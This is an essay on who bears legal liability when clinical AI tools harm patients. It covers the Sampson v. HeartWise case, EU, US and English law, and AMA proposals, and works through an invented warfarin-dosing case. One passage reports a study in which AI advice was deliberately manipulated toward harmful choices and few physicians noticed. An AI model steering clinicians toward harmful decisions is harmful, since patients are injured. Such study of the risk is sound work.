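This is a good objection to vague warnings, but it doesn't defeat the rule altogether. A physician relies on the maker's trial results to judge a drug's safety because she can't test it herself. She could use an AI tool in much the same way if the developer told her how often it fails, on which questions and for which patients. Only the developer can collect that information across thousands of answers, but the physician may know something about her patient that no one else does, such as that he has stopped taking one of his medicines.

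### The Alabama heart-screening case

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and Sampson wanted to know whether he had inherited it. The clinic, Isaac Health, licensed a screening programme from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose staff entered them into its software. The software labelled each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

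Sampson's report listed the ultrasound measurements of his left ventricle as normal. One of the clinic's doctors had read his EKG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as normal too. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it, and the trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. Bettelheim reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* is less favourable to the developer than Bettelheim's account.

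The court used the licence, which stated that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", to work out what HeartWise had agreed to do. HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. The doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, making a diagnosis and referring patients to a specialist. But the court accepted that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient. It said HeartWise would have been responsible if it had entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate rules to sort results into normal and abnormal.

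The widow had alleged neither. Her complaint accused HeartWise of misreading the tests and failing to diagnose her husband, but reading tests and diagnosing patients were not its jobs. Her own cardiologist testified that the programme was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it, but he said he was not criticising HeartWise. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but she had not alleged this in her complaint, and neither of her experts supported it. The court added that her negligence claim was really about medical care. Alabama has a separate statute for such claims, and she had conceded that it did not apply to HeartWise.

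HeartWise won on negligence, but the court revived the fraud claim against it. The widow alleged that the company's website had falsely presented the programme as able to detect serious heart conditions. The court found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the website had helped persuade Sampson to go. One judge dissented on this point, noting that when a form asked Sampson how he had heard about the clinic, he answered "Sister". The court did not decide whether the website's claims were false or had caused his death. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, who had never asked the trial court to dismiss those claims.

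A licence that leaves decisions to physicians is therefore only a partial defence. It helped HeartWise against the charge of bad medical care, but a patient with evidence that the software's rules were wrong might have won. The developer of a language model would find it harder to draw the same line between reporting test results and interpreting them, because its tool may interpret the results and suggest the diagnosis. The developer should also be careful about advertising its tool as highly accurate if the licence tells physicians to verify everything, because an injured patient could contrast the two statements in court.

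### Claims against the hospital

Under vicarious liability, a hospital is normally liable when its employees are negligent at work. This would help the man with kidney failure only if he could show that an employee was negligent. If his physician acted reasonably, he might try to show instead that the technicians who installed the update were negligent. In the United States, many hospital physicians are independent contractors, so a hospital can sometimes avoid liability even for a physician who was negligent.

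A hospital can't be vicariously liable for the model itself, because one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person, and an AI system isn't one (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026).

The hospital may itself have been negligent in choosing, testing or maintaining the tool. The man's lawyers would want to know whether the hospital tried the update on sample records before using it on patients, whether staff had reported odd doses, and how it responded. Courts in many US states recognise a hospital's own duty to keep its equipment safe and oversee the care it provides. Phillips argues that someone in a hospital's procurement team surely owes patients and doctors some duty to assess and monitor an AI tool. But an i-law article on AI and mammograms calls this kind of claim a last resort in England, because the patient must prove that the purchasing process was careless.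 The documents that would show this belong to the hospital and its supplier.

English law offers an easier route. A hospital has a non-delegable duty to its patients, meaning it can pay someone else to do part of its work but stays responsible for their care. The UK taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals) that buys a diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. Mandagere explains that the trust can't escape liability by blaming a defect on the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. Mishcon de Reya adds that this applies even if the trust wasn't negligent in allowing the tool's use.

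The law is less clear when nobody was negligent. Mondaq's *Medical Law Briefing December 2021* (2021) quotes the test from *Woodland*, the leading case, which requires negligence by the third party that did the delegated work. In the kidney case, the developer was probably careless to release the update without testing it properly, so the man can meet that requirement. But if the developer did everything reasonable and the model still invented a dose, the patient may have no claim against the trust unless the courts relax the test. The model can't be negligent, because it isn't a legal person. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that the defence in such a case will argue that relying on the tool was reasonable and the claim must fail.

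A patient whose injury has several causes may find it easier to prove causation, because English courts sometimes accept that a careless act "materially contributed" to an injury even if the patient can't show that he would have been unharmed without it. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this shouldn't apply to AI. Mandagere adds that if a developer should have recorded certain inputs and didn't, a court may read the patient's evidence generously, because the missing record made his case harder to prove.

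### Contracts that move the cost back to the hospital

A hospital that has paid a patient will usually want to recover the money from the developer, but its contract may prevent this. Dan Silverboard, a US health care lawyer interviewed in *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), said that many contracts require a physician to sign off on the tool's recommendations and contain broad disclaimers of liability. In his view, a developer could still be liable if its program was wholly deficient, for example because it was trained on false data.

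An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses, and either the hospital or the developer can make one. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for the dosing tool, and its contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the man with kidney failure wins $3 million from the hospital, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 from the developer, and it or its insurer must pay at least $2.8 million. If the hospital has also promised to indemnify the developer, it may have to reimburse whatever the developer pays the patient directly.

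Such clauses determine who pays in the end, but they don't normally take away the patient's own claim, because he never agreed to them. The Alabama case shows that a contract can still affect the patient indirectly, because a court may use it to decide which tasks the developer was responsible for.

In England, a hospital without an indemnity can claim a share of the damages from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the developer was also liable to the patient for the same injury. If the software was not legally a product and the developer was not negligent, the hospital gets nothing. Clyde & Co therefore describe robust indemnities as crucial when an NHS trust buys an AI tool.

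Even a generous indemnity is of little use if the developer cannot pay. Silverboard said that 85% of investment in health care AI goes to start-ups, some of which will presumably have closed by the time a claim is decided. Phillips points out that a supplier may also be in another country. Hospitals should therefore check that the developer has enough insurance. They should also check their own policies, because Clyde & Co warn that policies may neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from AI.

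Other clauses can prevent injuries. Silverboard recommends requiring the developer to keep testing its tool for accuracy and bias and to report problems. A clause requiring notice of each update and time for the hospital to test it might have protected the man with kidney failure.

### Three legal systems in December 2026

| | United States | European Union | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
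| Is stand-alone software a product? | Unsettled, and state laws differ | Yes, under the new directive | Probably not |
| What must the patient prove against the developer? | Often a safer design or an inadequate warning, or else negligence | A defect that caused the injury, and courts can sometimes presume either | Negligence, unless the software is part of a physical product |
| When is the hospital liable? | When its employees or the hospital itself were negligent | National law decides | Also when it breaches its non-delegable duty |
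| What could change this? | New court rulings and state laws | National laws that adopt the directive | Legislation after a Law Commission report in late 2027 |

The man with kidney failure would have his clearest claim against the developer under European Union law. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that the new Product Liability Directive covers software, updates and AI. He would not have to prove that the developer was careless in releasing the update. A court could also presume a defect if the developer withheld relevant evidence, or if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and he showed that a defect was likely. These rules address most of the evidence problems that Capsticks describes. The developer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient.

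The directive applies only to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, which did not clearly cover software. Developers replace language models so often that most tools should soon fall under the directive, although a minor update probably won't make an old tool a new product. A hospital that substantially modifies a tool, perhaps by retraining it on the hospital's own records, could become liable as a manufacturer.

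Patients also need their country to have adopted the directive. According to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?*, member states had until 9 December 2026 to do so, and *Beyond Automation* stresses that the law's practical effect depends on how each country implements it. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there can't rely on the directive alone to sue a developer, because a directive doesn't impose duties on private companies until the country adopts it into national law.

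Each country still sets its own rules for claims that a hospital or physician was at fault. The EU considered a separate AI Liability Directive but dropped it, according to Mishcon de Reya. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* adds that a physician is not responsible for a technical fault in a device merely because she used it.

In England and Wales, the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it defines a product as goods or electricity. Medical Protection, a doctors' organisation, says courts have held that software is not a product under the Act. Phillips thinks the law is not entirely settled. Clyde & Co conclude that a chatbot used by a clinician may fall outside the Act, while radiology equipment with built-in AI might fall within it. A patient harmed by a model's mistake could therefore have to prove negligence if the clinician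 used the model in a web browser, but not if the same model was built into the equipment. Medical Protection's deputy medical director told New Law Journal that patients may by default claim against the tool's users, specifically the NHS, instead of its producer.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, wants to close this gap. Its consultation *Product liability*, opened on 8 October 2026, provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products however the customer receives them. It also proposes a presumption of defect, which the developer could rebut, when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, so the current definition will probably apply for at least another year or two.

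### How device regulation affects a claim

Regulators decide which tools a developer must have assessed before selling them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or EKG recordings.
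- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets her independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

A tool that searches the literature for physicians and links to its sources could plausibly meet all four criteria. One that analyzes mammograms fails the first, and a chatbot that advises patients fails the third. The FDA revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, and Etkin and Joralemon note that the new version still assumes a clinician is supervising.

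The exemption doesn't protect a developer from being sued, but the features that qualify a tool for it can help in court. If a tool shows its sources, the developer can argue that the physician had everything she needed to spot the mistake. But the condition is that she can review the basis for the answer, not that physicians do this well in practice. Chanda and colleagues' study showed that physicians often accept a wrong answer when a citation seems to support it. The reason a language model gives for its answer can also be convincing yet have little to do with how the model produced the answer.

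The FDA also doesn't review an exempt tool's accuracy before physicians use it, so a hospital can't cite such a review to defend its choice of tool. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that approval by the FDA's strictest route blocks many state-law claims about a device's design and warnings. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes, which give their makers much less protection. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework.

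The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most AI that needs an outside assessment as a medical device. The developer must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

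A hospital might use this duty to blame the physician, since she was overseeing the tool. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* warns that she may find it nearly impossible to recognise errors when she can't see how a system reached its result. But she and her patient could also use the duty to argue against the hospital if it didn't train her or gave her too little time to check the tool's advice.

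The oversight duty could also help the patient against the developer. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Suppose the dosing tool hid the date of the kidney test it had used, so physicians could not see that the result was old. Once the oversight duty applies, the patient could argue that hiding the date broke it. If the court agreed, the developer would have to prove that its tool was not defective.

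## Comparing proposals for dividing responsibility

Under current law, a patient can have nobody to claim against, and a physician can have to pay for an error she had little chance of noticing. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a November 2025 World Health Organization survey of Europe, in which only four countries had liability standards for errors by AI systems. Doctors' organisations, regulators and scholars have since proposed several ways of dividing the responsibility. An invented case shows where these proposals differ.

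A 74-year-old woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. Her physician adjusts the dose using a blood test called the INR, which should be between 2 and 3 for her. A higher number means her blood clots more slowly. Today's result is 3.4, so most physicians would leave the dose alone or lower it slightly. But a dosing tool built on a language model uses a result of 1.6 from five weeks ago and advises raising the dose from 35 to 40 mg a week. The physician agrees. Ten days later the woman has a serious stomach bleed, and her losses come to $1 million.

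In the version of the case that looks worst for the physician, the tool showed the old result and its date under its advice, and she was free to ignore the tool. The developer had also disclosed that one in 200 of the doses the tool recommends is wrong, usually because of an out-of-date result.

### Five principles

One principle is that responsibility follows control. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a version developed by Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis. He traces human choices through five layers: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the monitoring afterwards. In the warfarin case, that means questioning whoever let the tool use old results, whoever connected it to the laboratory's system, the physician, and whoever should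 have been watching for odd doses. He adds that developers can be responsible for known kinds of failure even if they can't predict each output. The layers are useful for identifying whom to question, but almost everyone they identify made some choice, so they don't settle how much each should pay.

Responsibility could also go to whoever has the relevant knowledge. The developer knows how often its tool uses old results. The physician may be the only one who knows that her patient has started taking ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely.

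Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the AMA, told Law360 that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. If the tool makes 100,000 recommendations a year and physicians spend 30 seconds each time checking the date of the blood test, they spend more than 800 hours a year on it. In a few days, a programmer could probably make the tool refuse to advise without a recent result, so the developer can prevent this error with far less work. The physician can deal with the ibuprofen more easily than the developer can, because she only has to ask one question.

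Under a fourth principle, whoever profits from the tool pays for the harm it causes. This principle may matter more if hospitals can charge for a model's work. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes a proposed AMA billing framework that would let hospitals seek payment for analyses software produces without a physician's involvement at the point of care. A hospital that collected the fee could hardly claim that a physician was entirely responsible for the result. But profit doesn't reliably indicate fault, since a developer can build a tool carelessly and still lose money on it.

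Finally, the party best able to insure against injuries could pay for them. If one recommendation in a million causes a $1 million injury, a developer can cover the cost by charging a dollar more per recommendation. This compensates patients, but the developer has little financial reason to improve if its insurance premium stays the same regardless of its record.

The AMA's governance framework of 13 October 2026 combines several of these principles. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability by authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Assigning accountability by ability to prevent harm seems the best way to reduce future injuries, but it doesn't ensure compensation for the patient, because the party that could have prevented the error may be unable to pay.

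### The liability sink argument

Some argue that physicians are becoming liability sinks, blamed for errors they have little control over. This argument assumes that it is fair to blame someone only if she had a real chance to prevent the harm. A physician doesn't choose the model's training data or approve its updates, and she usually doesn't decide how many patients she sees in an hour. If licences and contracts still leave the final decision to her, she takes the blame, and the people who could fix the tool have less reason to do so.

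*Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (KevinMD, 2026), by a clinician who used to give independent medical opinions for the state of Texas, argues that real review requires a framework, the records, enough time to compare them, and the authority to reach one's own decision. A clinician who receives a finished note to sign may have none of these. A developer's disclaimer can make her position worse, because by accepting the terms she agrees in writing that the judgement was hers alone.

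A US federal rule on discrimination in health programmes raises a similar problem by requiring physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* objects to the new duties and the risk of penalties. One physician usually sees too few patients to tell whether a tool works worse for one group than another, while the developer and a large hospital can measure the difference.

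The usual reply is that someone who is free to refuse advice is responsible for accepting it. The physician in the warfarin case could have read a date on her screen. If she isn't responsible for overlooking it, her approval seems to serve no purpose. Physicians already work under a similar rule, which depends on whether they could reasonably have noticed the mistake. A physician who follows a colleague's suggestion is still responsible for the prescription, but one who relies on a laboratory result isn't normally at fault if the laboratory mixed up two samples.

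This reply is convincing for errors that a competent physician could have caught in the time she had, but many errors may be harder to catch. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians received AI advice on written neurocritical-care cases. When the researchers deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% otherwise. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot than advice designed to mislead, but a right to refuse helps little when physicians almost never notice the error.

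The liability sink argument is therefore a good reason not to make physicians bear all the liability, but a much weaker reason to exempt them entirely.

### The physician answers for everything she signs

The simplest scheme makes the physician responsible for whatever she signs. According to Ehrenfeld, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license and discipline physicians, published principles that would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools.

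Holding physicians responsible for the answers they sign has some advantages. The patient knows whom to claim against without learning how the software works, and the physician has a strong reason to read an answer before signing it. Licensing boards also have authority over physicians but not developers, which may partly explain why the Federation concentrated on physicians.

Glenn Cohen, who co-wrote the 2019 JAMA article on AI and malpractice, told Law360 that he was surprised by the emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly, and also pointed to developers. Ehrenfeld told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided", because the party responsible will often be the developer, the vendor or the buyer.

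Some people who accept the physician's final responsibility also want requirements for developers. A speaker quoted in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* said that physicians who use AI are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes. The speaker therefore wanted developers to face mandatory disclosure, so that physicians know exactly what a tool can and can't do.

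Applied literally, sole liability is stricter than negligence law, because the physician would pay even if she had taken reasonable care. It would also do little to get a badly designed tool fixed. The warfarin patient's physician might check every date from then on, but the developer would still owe nothing, and thousands of other physicians would have to learn to check the dates too.

### The AMA's framework and its November policy

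The AMA published a liability framework on 29 October 2026. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the ones who prevent clinical AI from harming patients when they don't control much of its development and deployment.

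A separate proposal, the Pillay Framework, divides responsibility among developers, health systems and clinicians. As Becker's Hospital Review describes it, developers are accountable for design, performance claims and known limitations. Health systems are accountable for buying carefully, testing locally, fitting the tool into the workflow and training staff. Clinicians are accountable for using the tool appropriately and checking its output in proportion to the risk. In the warfarin case, all three would be partly responsible. The developer designed a tool that accepted a five-week-old result, the hospital presumably never tested how it handled old results, and the physician didn't check the date before raising the dose of a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

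Shared responsibility can leave the patient without full compensation. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and assigns half of the blame to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the physician, but the developer is bankrupt and pays nothing. In US states where each party owes only its own share, the patient would collect $500,000. If any one party could be made to pay the full sum, she would collect all of it, and the hospital and physician would bear the developer's share.

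On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets the association's policy, went further. Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* report its main demands:

- Physicians should have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended.
- They should also have protection when they choose not to use a tool or decline to follow its recommendation.
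- If a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician.
- If an organisation requires physicians to use a particular product and it makes a harmful error, that organisation should be responsible. This covers hospitals, health systems, insurers and health technology vendors.
- Developers should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

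Compulsory insurance would reduce the risk that the developer can't pay. The protection for physicians is harder to assess because it depends heavily on how legislators write it. If a tool's instructions require physicians to verify every dose, a developer will argue that the warfarin physician did not use the tool as intended. Developers could therefore remove most of the protection by adding one sentence to their instructions. Legislators could prevent this by protecting any physician who made the checks that are realistic in an ordinary appointment.

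Protection for declining advice could also mean two things. On a narrow reading, ignoring a model is not negligent in itself, and a court still asks whether the physician's own decision was reasonable. This is sensible and close to current law. On a broad reading, a physician who rejects advice can't be liable for the result. Suppose the tool had correctly advised a lower dose, the physician had carelessly refused, and the patient had bled. The developer would owe nothing because the tool was not defective, and under the broad reading neither would the physician. The patient would go without compensation unless they had a claim against the hospital.

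The AMA represents physicians, whom its policy would protect, and the policy follows from positions it already held. In 2025 the AMA told the federal government that it supported limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an earlier policy that called for clearly aligned liability and incentives when the use of AI is mandatory.

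Three days after the vote, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards published the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability. NewsBreak's *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce as priorities. The two organisations had disagreed about sole liability, so the joint publication suggests some willingness to work together, but it does not show that they agree on how to divide responsibility. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), the Federation had convened a workgroup only in early October to start on recommendations for medical boards.

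The Federation's position will matter even if legislators adopt the AMA's policy, because a law that protects a physician from paying damages doesn't by itself stop a board from warning her or restricting her licence.

### Treating AI as a product

The Medical Protection Society called in June 2026 for UK law to treat AI as a product. The law probably doesn't treat stand-alone software that way now. The society defends doctors, who would benefit from the change, but the Law Commission provisionally proposed something similar in October.

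If English law treated AI as a product, the warfarin patient would only have to show that the tool was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the bleed. A dosing tool that uses a five-week-old test result instead of today's seems clearly less safe than that.

The case would be harder if the tool had the right result and chose a dose that some specialists would defend. Language models produce both identifiable faults and debatable medical judgements, and product liability works better for the faults.

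Under this change, the patient could still sue the physician for negligence and, if the claims against the physician and the developer both succeeded, collect the full sum from either. The physician and the developer would then settle their shares between them. This is better for the patient than the AMA's policy, because they don't have to work out who was mainly at fault before they get paid. It also gives both the physician and the developer some reason to be careful.

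### Making the hospital or a fund pay

Under hospital-wide liability, a patient injured by substandard care claims against the hospital, whichever member of staff or supplier was at fault. English NHS hospitals already pay for negligence by the doctors they employ. A full scheme would extend this to independent physicians and AI tools. The warfarin patient would then claim only against the hospital, which could seek money from the developer afterwards.

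Unlike individual physicians, hospitals can refuse to buy a tool, test it on old records, allow more time for risky decisions and notice when several patients on warfarin have bled. Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, write that California hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, will be responsible for how AI behaves in patient care.

The scheme suits large hospitals better than small clinics. A clinic with two physicians has no staff to test a model and little power to negotiate with its developer. One $1 million claim could ruin the clinic if its insurance didn't cover AI. A hospital that pays for every mistake may also start telling physicians when to follow the tool. That would help if the hospital had good evidence about which advice to trust, but it would do harm if the hospital only wanted to avoid arguments in court.

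Hospitals generally prefer to make developers and vendors responsible for monitoring. According to Bettelheim, they argue that many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify. This is a fair objection to making a hospital explain why a model chose a dose. It is a less convincing reason not to monitor the results, since a hospital can notice that its patients' INRs are running high without knowing how the model works.

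A no-fault scheme pays patients for certain injuries without determining who was careless. New Zealand has had one for accidents since 1974, and people it covers generally can't sue for compensatory damages. For injuries involving AI, the main attraction is that the patient doesn't have to prove what happened inside the model. She could receive compensation even if the developer, hospital and physician had all acted reasonably.

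No-fault schemes often pay less than a successful lawsuit would. New Zealand's, for example, replaces up to 80% of lost earnings. That would be no use to a retired woman, though she could still get help with treatment and care. But many injured patients never sue, and some who do sue lose, so a patient who values certainty might reasonably prefer a smaller payment.

Under a no-fault scheme, someone still has to decide which injuries qualify for compensation. Warfarin can cause bleeding even at the right dose, so when a patient bleeds after taking the wrong dose, someone must decide whether the error caused it. The scheme also needs a separate way to encourage safety, because if every developer is charged the same fee, a careless one pays no more than a careful one. Raising a developer's fee when its tool causes more injuries per million answers would help, but a new tool would have no injury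 record.

### Who pays for the bleed

The schemes have different effects on the warfarin patient and on the people who could prevent the next bleed. The table assumes the old test result caused the injury and the patient can prove it. "Visible" means the physician could see the old date. "Hidden" means the tool displayed the old result under today's date and she had no reasonable way to find out.

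| Scheme | Who pays if the error was visible | Who pays if it was hidden | Who has most reason to prevent the next error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician answers for everything signed | Physician | Physician | Physician |
| AMA framework of 29 October | Probably developer, hospital and physician | Developer or hospital, or both | Each party, for the part it controls |
| AMA policy of 9 November | Developer, if the physician used the tool as intended | Developer | Developer |
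| AI as a product | Developer, and physician if negligent | Developer | Developer, and physician for visible errors |
| Hospital-wide liability | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital, which can put pressure on the developer |
| No-fault compensation | A fund | A fund | Whoever pays more into the fund after injuries |

Where the payment columns list the physician, her insurer usually pays, so the money may affect her less than the table suggests. She still has reason to avoid a claim, which can take years and damage her reputation.

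In the faulty-input case, hiding the date removes the best argument for making the physician pay. Bettelheim reports that the AMA itself raises this problem, giving the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, inputs that a physician may be unable to verify. If she must pay anyway, she can protect herself only by no longer using the tool or by repeating its work.

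The hidden error could also be the hospital's fault, if its own data link changed the date before the result reached the tool. The developer could then argue that its product worked properly with the information it received, and the patient's product claim might fail. Hospital-wide liability would avoid this problem because the hospital would pay whether the fault was in the link or the model. The AMA's three-way framework could reach the same outcome, but only after someone established where the date changed.

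**Compulsory use.** Suppose the date was visible but the hospital required physicians to consult the tool before changing any warfarin dose. Under the AMA's November policy, the hospital becomes responsible alongside the developer or instead of it. The requirement has no effect on a no-fault payment and little on a product claim, since the tool is just as defective without it.

If a hospital required a physician to consult a tool but let her choose the dose, the hospital exposed her to the tool's error while she still controlled the prescription, so it seems fair for them to share the cost. If she had to give the recommended dose unless a committee approved an exception, the hospital made the decision and should pay.

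A hospital may also apply pressure less formally, by calling a tool optional but scheduling appointments so tightly that nobody can manage without it. KFF reports that a California law due to take effect in January 2027 will require health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. The law should protect physicians from direct orders, but a hospital could also cite it in court to argue that a physician was free to refuse. The guarantee is fair to physicians only if they also have time to exercise independent judgement.

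Suppose the date was visible and use was voluntary, but the developer knew that one in 200 doses was wrong and told nobody. Under the AMA's October framework, the developer's share of responsibility should increase, and the physician's should fall if disclosure would have made her check. Under a rule of sole liability, she would still pay everything. Under hospital-wide liability, the hospital would still compensate the patient but would have a much better case for recovering its money from the developer.

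Telling the physician the usual cause of errors would help her more than telling her the error rate. If she knew that most errors come from old test results, she could check the date of the results in a few seconds. If the developer told the hospital the usual cause and the hospital did not tell her, the hospital should pay more. In June 2026, the AMA adopted a policy on giving physicians information about decision-support tools that they can understand, evaluate and trust. Explaining the usual cause of errors would fit that policy better than giving a single accuracy figure.

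### Would a shield weaken the reason to check?

An obvious objection to the AMA's policy is that physicians who can't be liable for a tool's mistake have less reason to look for one. The number of wrong doses that reach patients is

E × (1 − c)

where E is the number of wrong doses the tool recommends and c is the share that physicians catch. Suppose a tool recommends 100 wrong doses a year and physicians catch 40, so 60 reach patients. If a shield halves the share they catch, 80 reach patients. But the developer, which now pays for the injuries, has more reason to improve the tool. If it reduces the wrong doses from 100 to 75, the number that reach patients returns to 60. A larger improvement makes patients safer than before.

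Nobody has measured how a shield would change either number in medicine. The trials described earlier used written cases, over which physicians could not be sued, so they show how well physicians detect errors but not whether fear of liability makes them more careful. Physicians also check answers because they don't want to injure anyone or lose their licences. A shield may therefore have little effect on c, especially for errors that are hard to notice.

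A shield that applied only to physicians who had made reasonable checks would mostly avoid the problem. It would change less than the AMA suggests in its campaign, since a physician who takes reasonable care is not negligent now, but it would provide more certainty. Mock jurors tend to blame a radiologist more when the AI was right, and a clear legal rule could protect a physician from a jury that judged her careful decision by its result. The shield should not protect the warfarin physician who ignored a visible date.

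Patients may care about human review itself. In polling reported by KFF, more adults were open to AI in health care if a human conducts a final review. A patient who accepts an AI tool on that condition would have good reason to object to a law that made the review less careful. She would also want to know that someone could compensate her if the review failed. The AMA's policy addresses her concern about compensation better than her concern about careful review.

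Developers can reply that liability for every error might drive useful tools off the market. Suppose a dosing tool prevents 30 serious bleeds and causes 10. Its developer could face 10 claims, but would gain from the 30 prevented bleeds only if hospitals pay more for a safer tool. If the developer withdraws the tool, patients are worse off overall. This is a reason to limit the size of payments or share the cost with hospitals that benefit, but not to leave the 10 injured patients to bear the loss.

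AdvaMed, which represents US device makers, focuses mainly on regulation. Bettelheim reports that it wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This is reasonable for a tool that drafts appointment letters, but a tool that recommends warfarin doses is risky enough to justify close monitoring. A developer that doesn't track its product after release may not learn about errors until patients sue.

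The product and hospital-wide schemes seem the most promising for this case. Both let a patient claim against a party that can change the tool or how people use it, and both still allow action against a physician who ignored an obvious warning. A no-fault fund would pay patients more reliably, but it would require much larger legal changes in most countries, and its effect on safety would depend on how it charged developers and hospitals.

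### Can the duty to explain move?

A developer, a hospital or a fund can take over responsibility for paying, but the duty to explain is harder to transfer. After the bleed, the woman will want to know why her dose went up, whether someone made a mistake, and what will happen now, even if the developer's insurer pays her.

TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a 2026 statement in which the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society set out the responsibilities physicians should keep as AI takes over more tasks. These include maintaining patients' trust and helping them understand their care. Physicians also remain ultimately responsible for making decisions that reflect patients' goals and circumstances. In the warfarin case, for instance, the physician would need to know whether the woman is more afraid of a stroke or a bleed.

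A physician can't always give the full explanation herself. If the tool didn't show the date of an old result, she can tell the woman that she followed its advice and why the dose seemed reasonable, but only the developer or the hospital can find out how that result came to be used. They should have to give her that information in a form she can pass on. The language model's account of its reasons isn't reliable enough to replace it.

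The liability scheme can affect how openly a physician speaks about a patient's injury. One who expects to pay for it has a reason to say little until she has talked to her lawyer. Many US states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, but fewer protect an admission of fault. A no-fault scheme or hospital-wide liability reduces the personal risk of being honest, though a physician may still worry about her licence.

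TechTarget also describes a JAMA viewpoint whose writers expect AI working alone to provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, in tasks that depend on medical reasoning. One of the writers heads the health care company Curai Health, and another founded a venture capital firm. If they are right, some patients may eventually have no physician who made or approved the decision. A hospital could then give the duty to another clinician, who could read the record, question the developer and talk to the patient. That clinician could explain what the tool did and what the hospital had learned, but she couldn't give her own reasons for choosing a treatment she didn't choose.

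## Writing the division down and checking that it works

Whichever liability scheme applies, a clinic has to decide who checks what when a physician asks a model a question, and it needs a way to tell whether those checks are done. The rule "Physicians must use their judgement when they consult AI" is no use, because almost nothing a physician does would clearly break it. "Before prescribing a blood thinner on the tool's advice, the physician opens the cited source" is better, because the software can log which sources she opened.

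### The AMA's four questions, filled in for one tool

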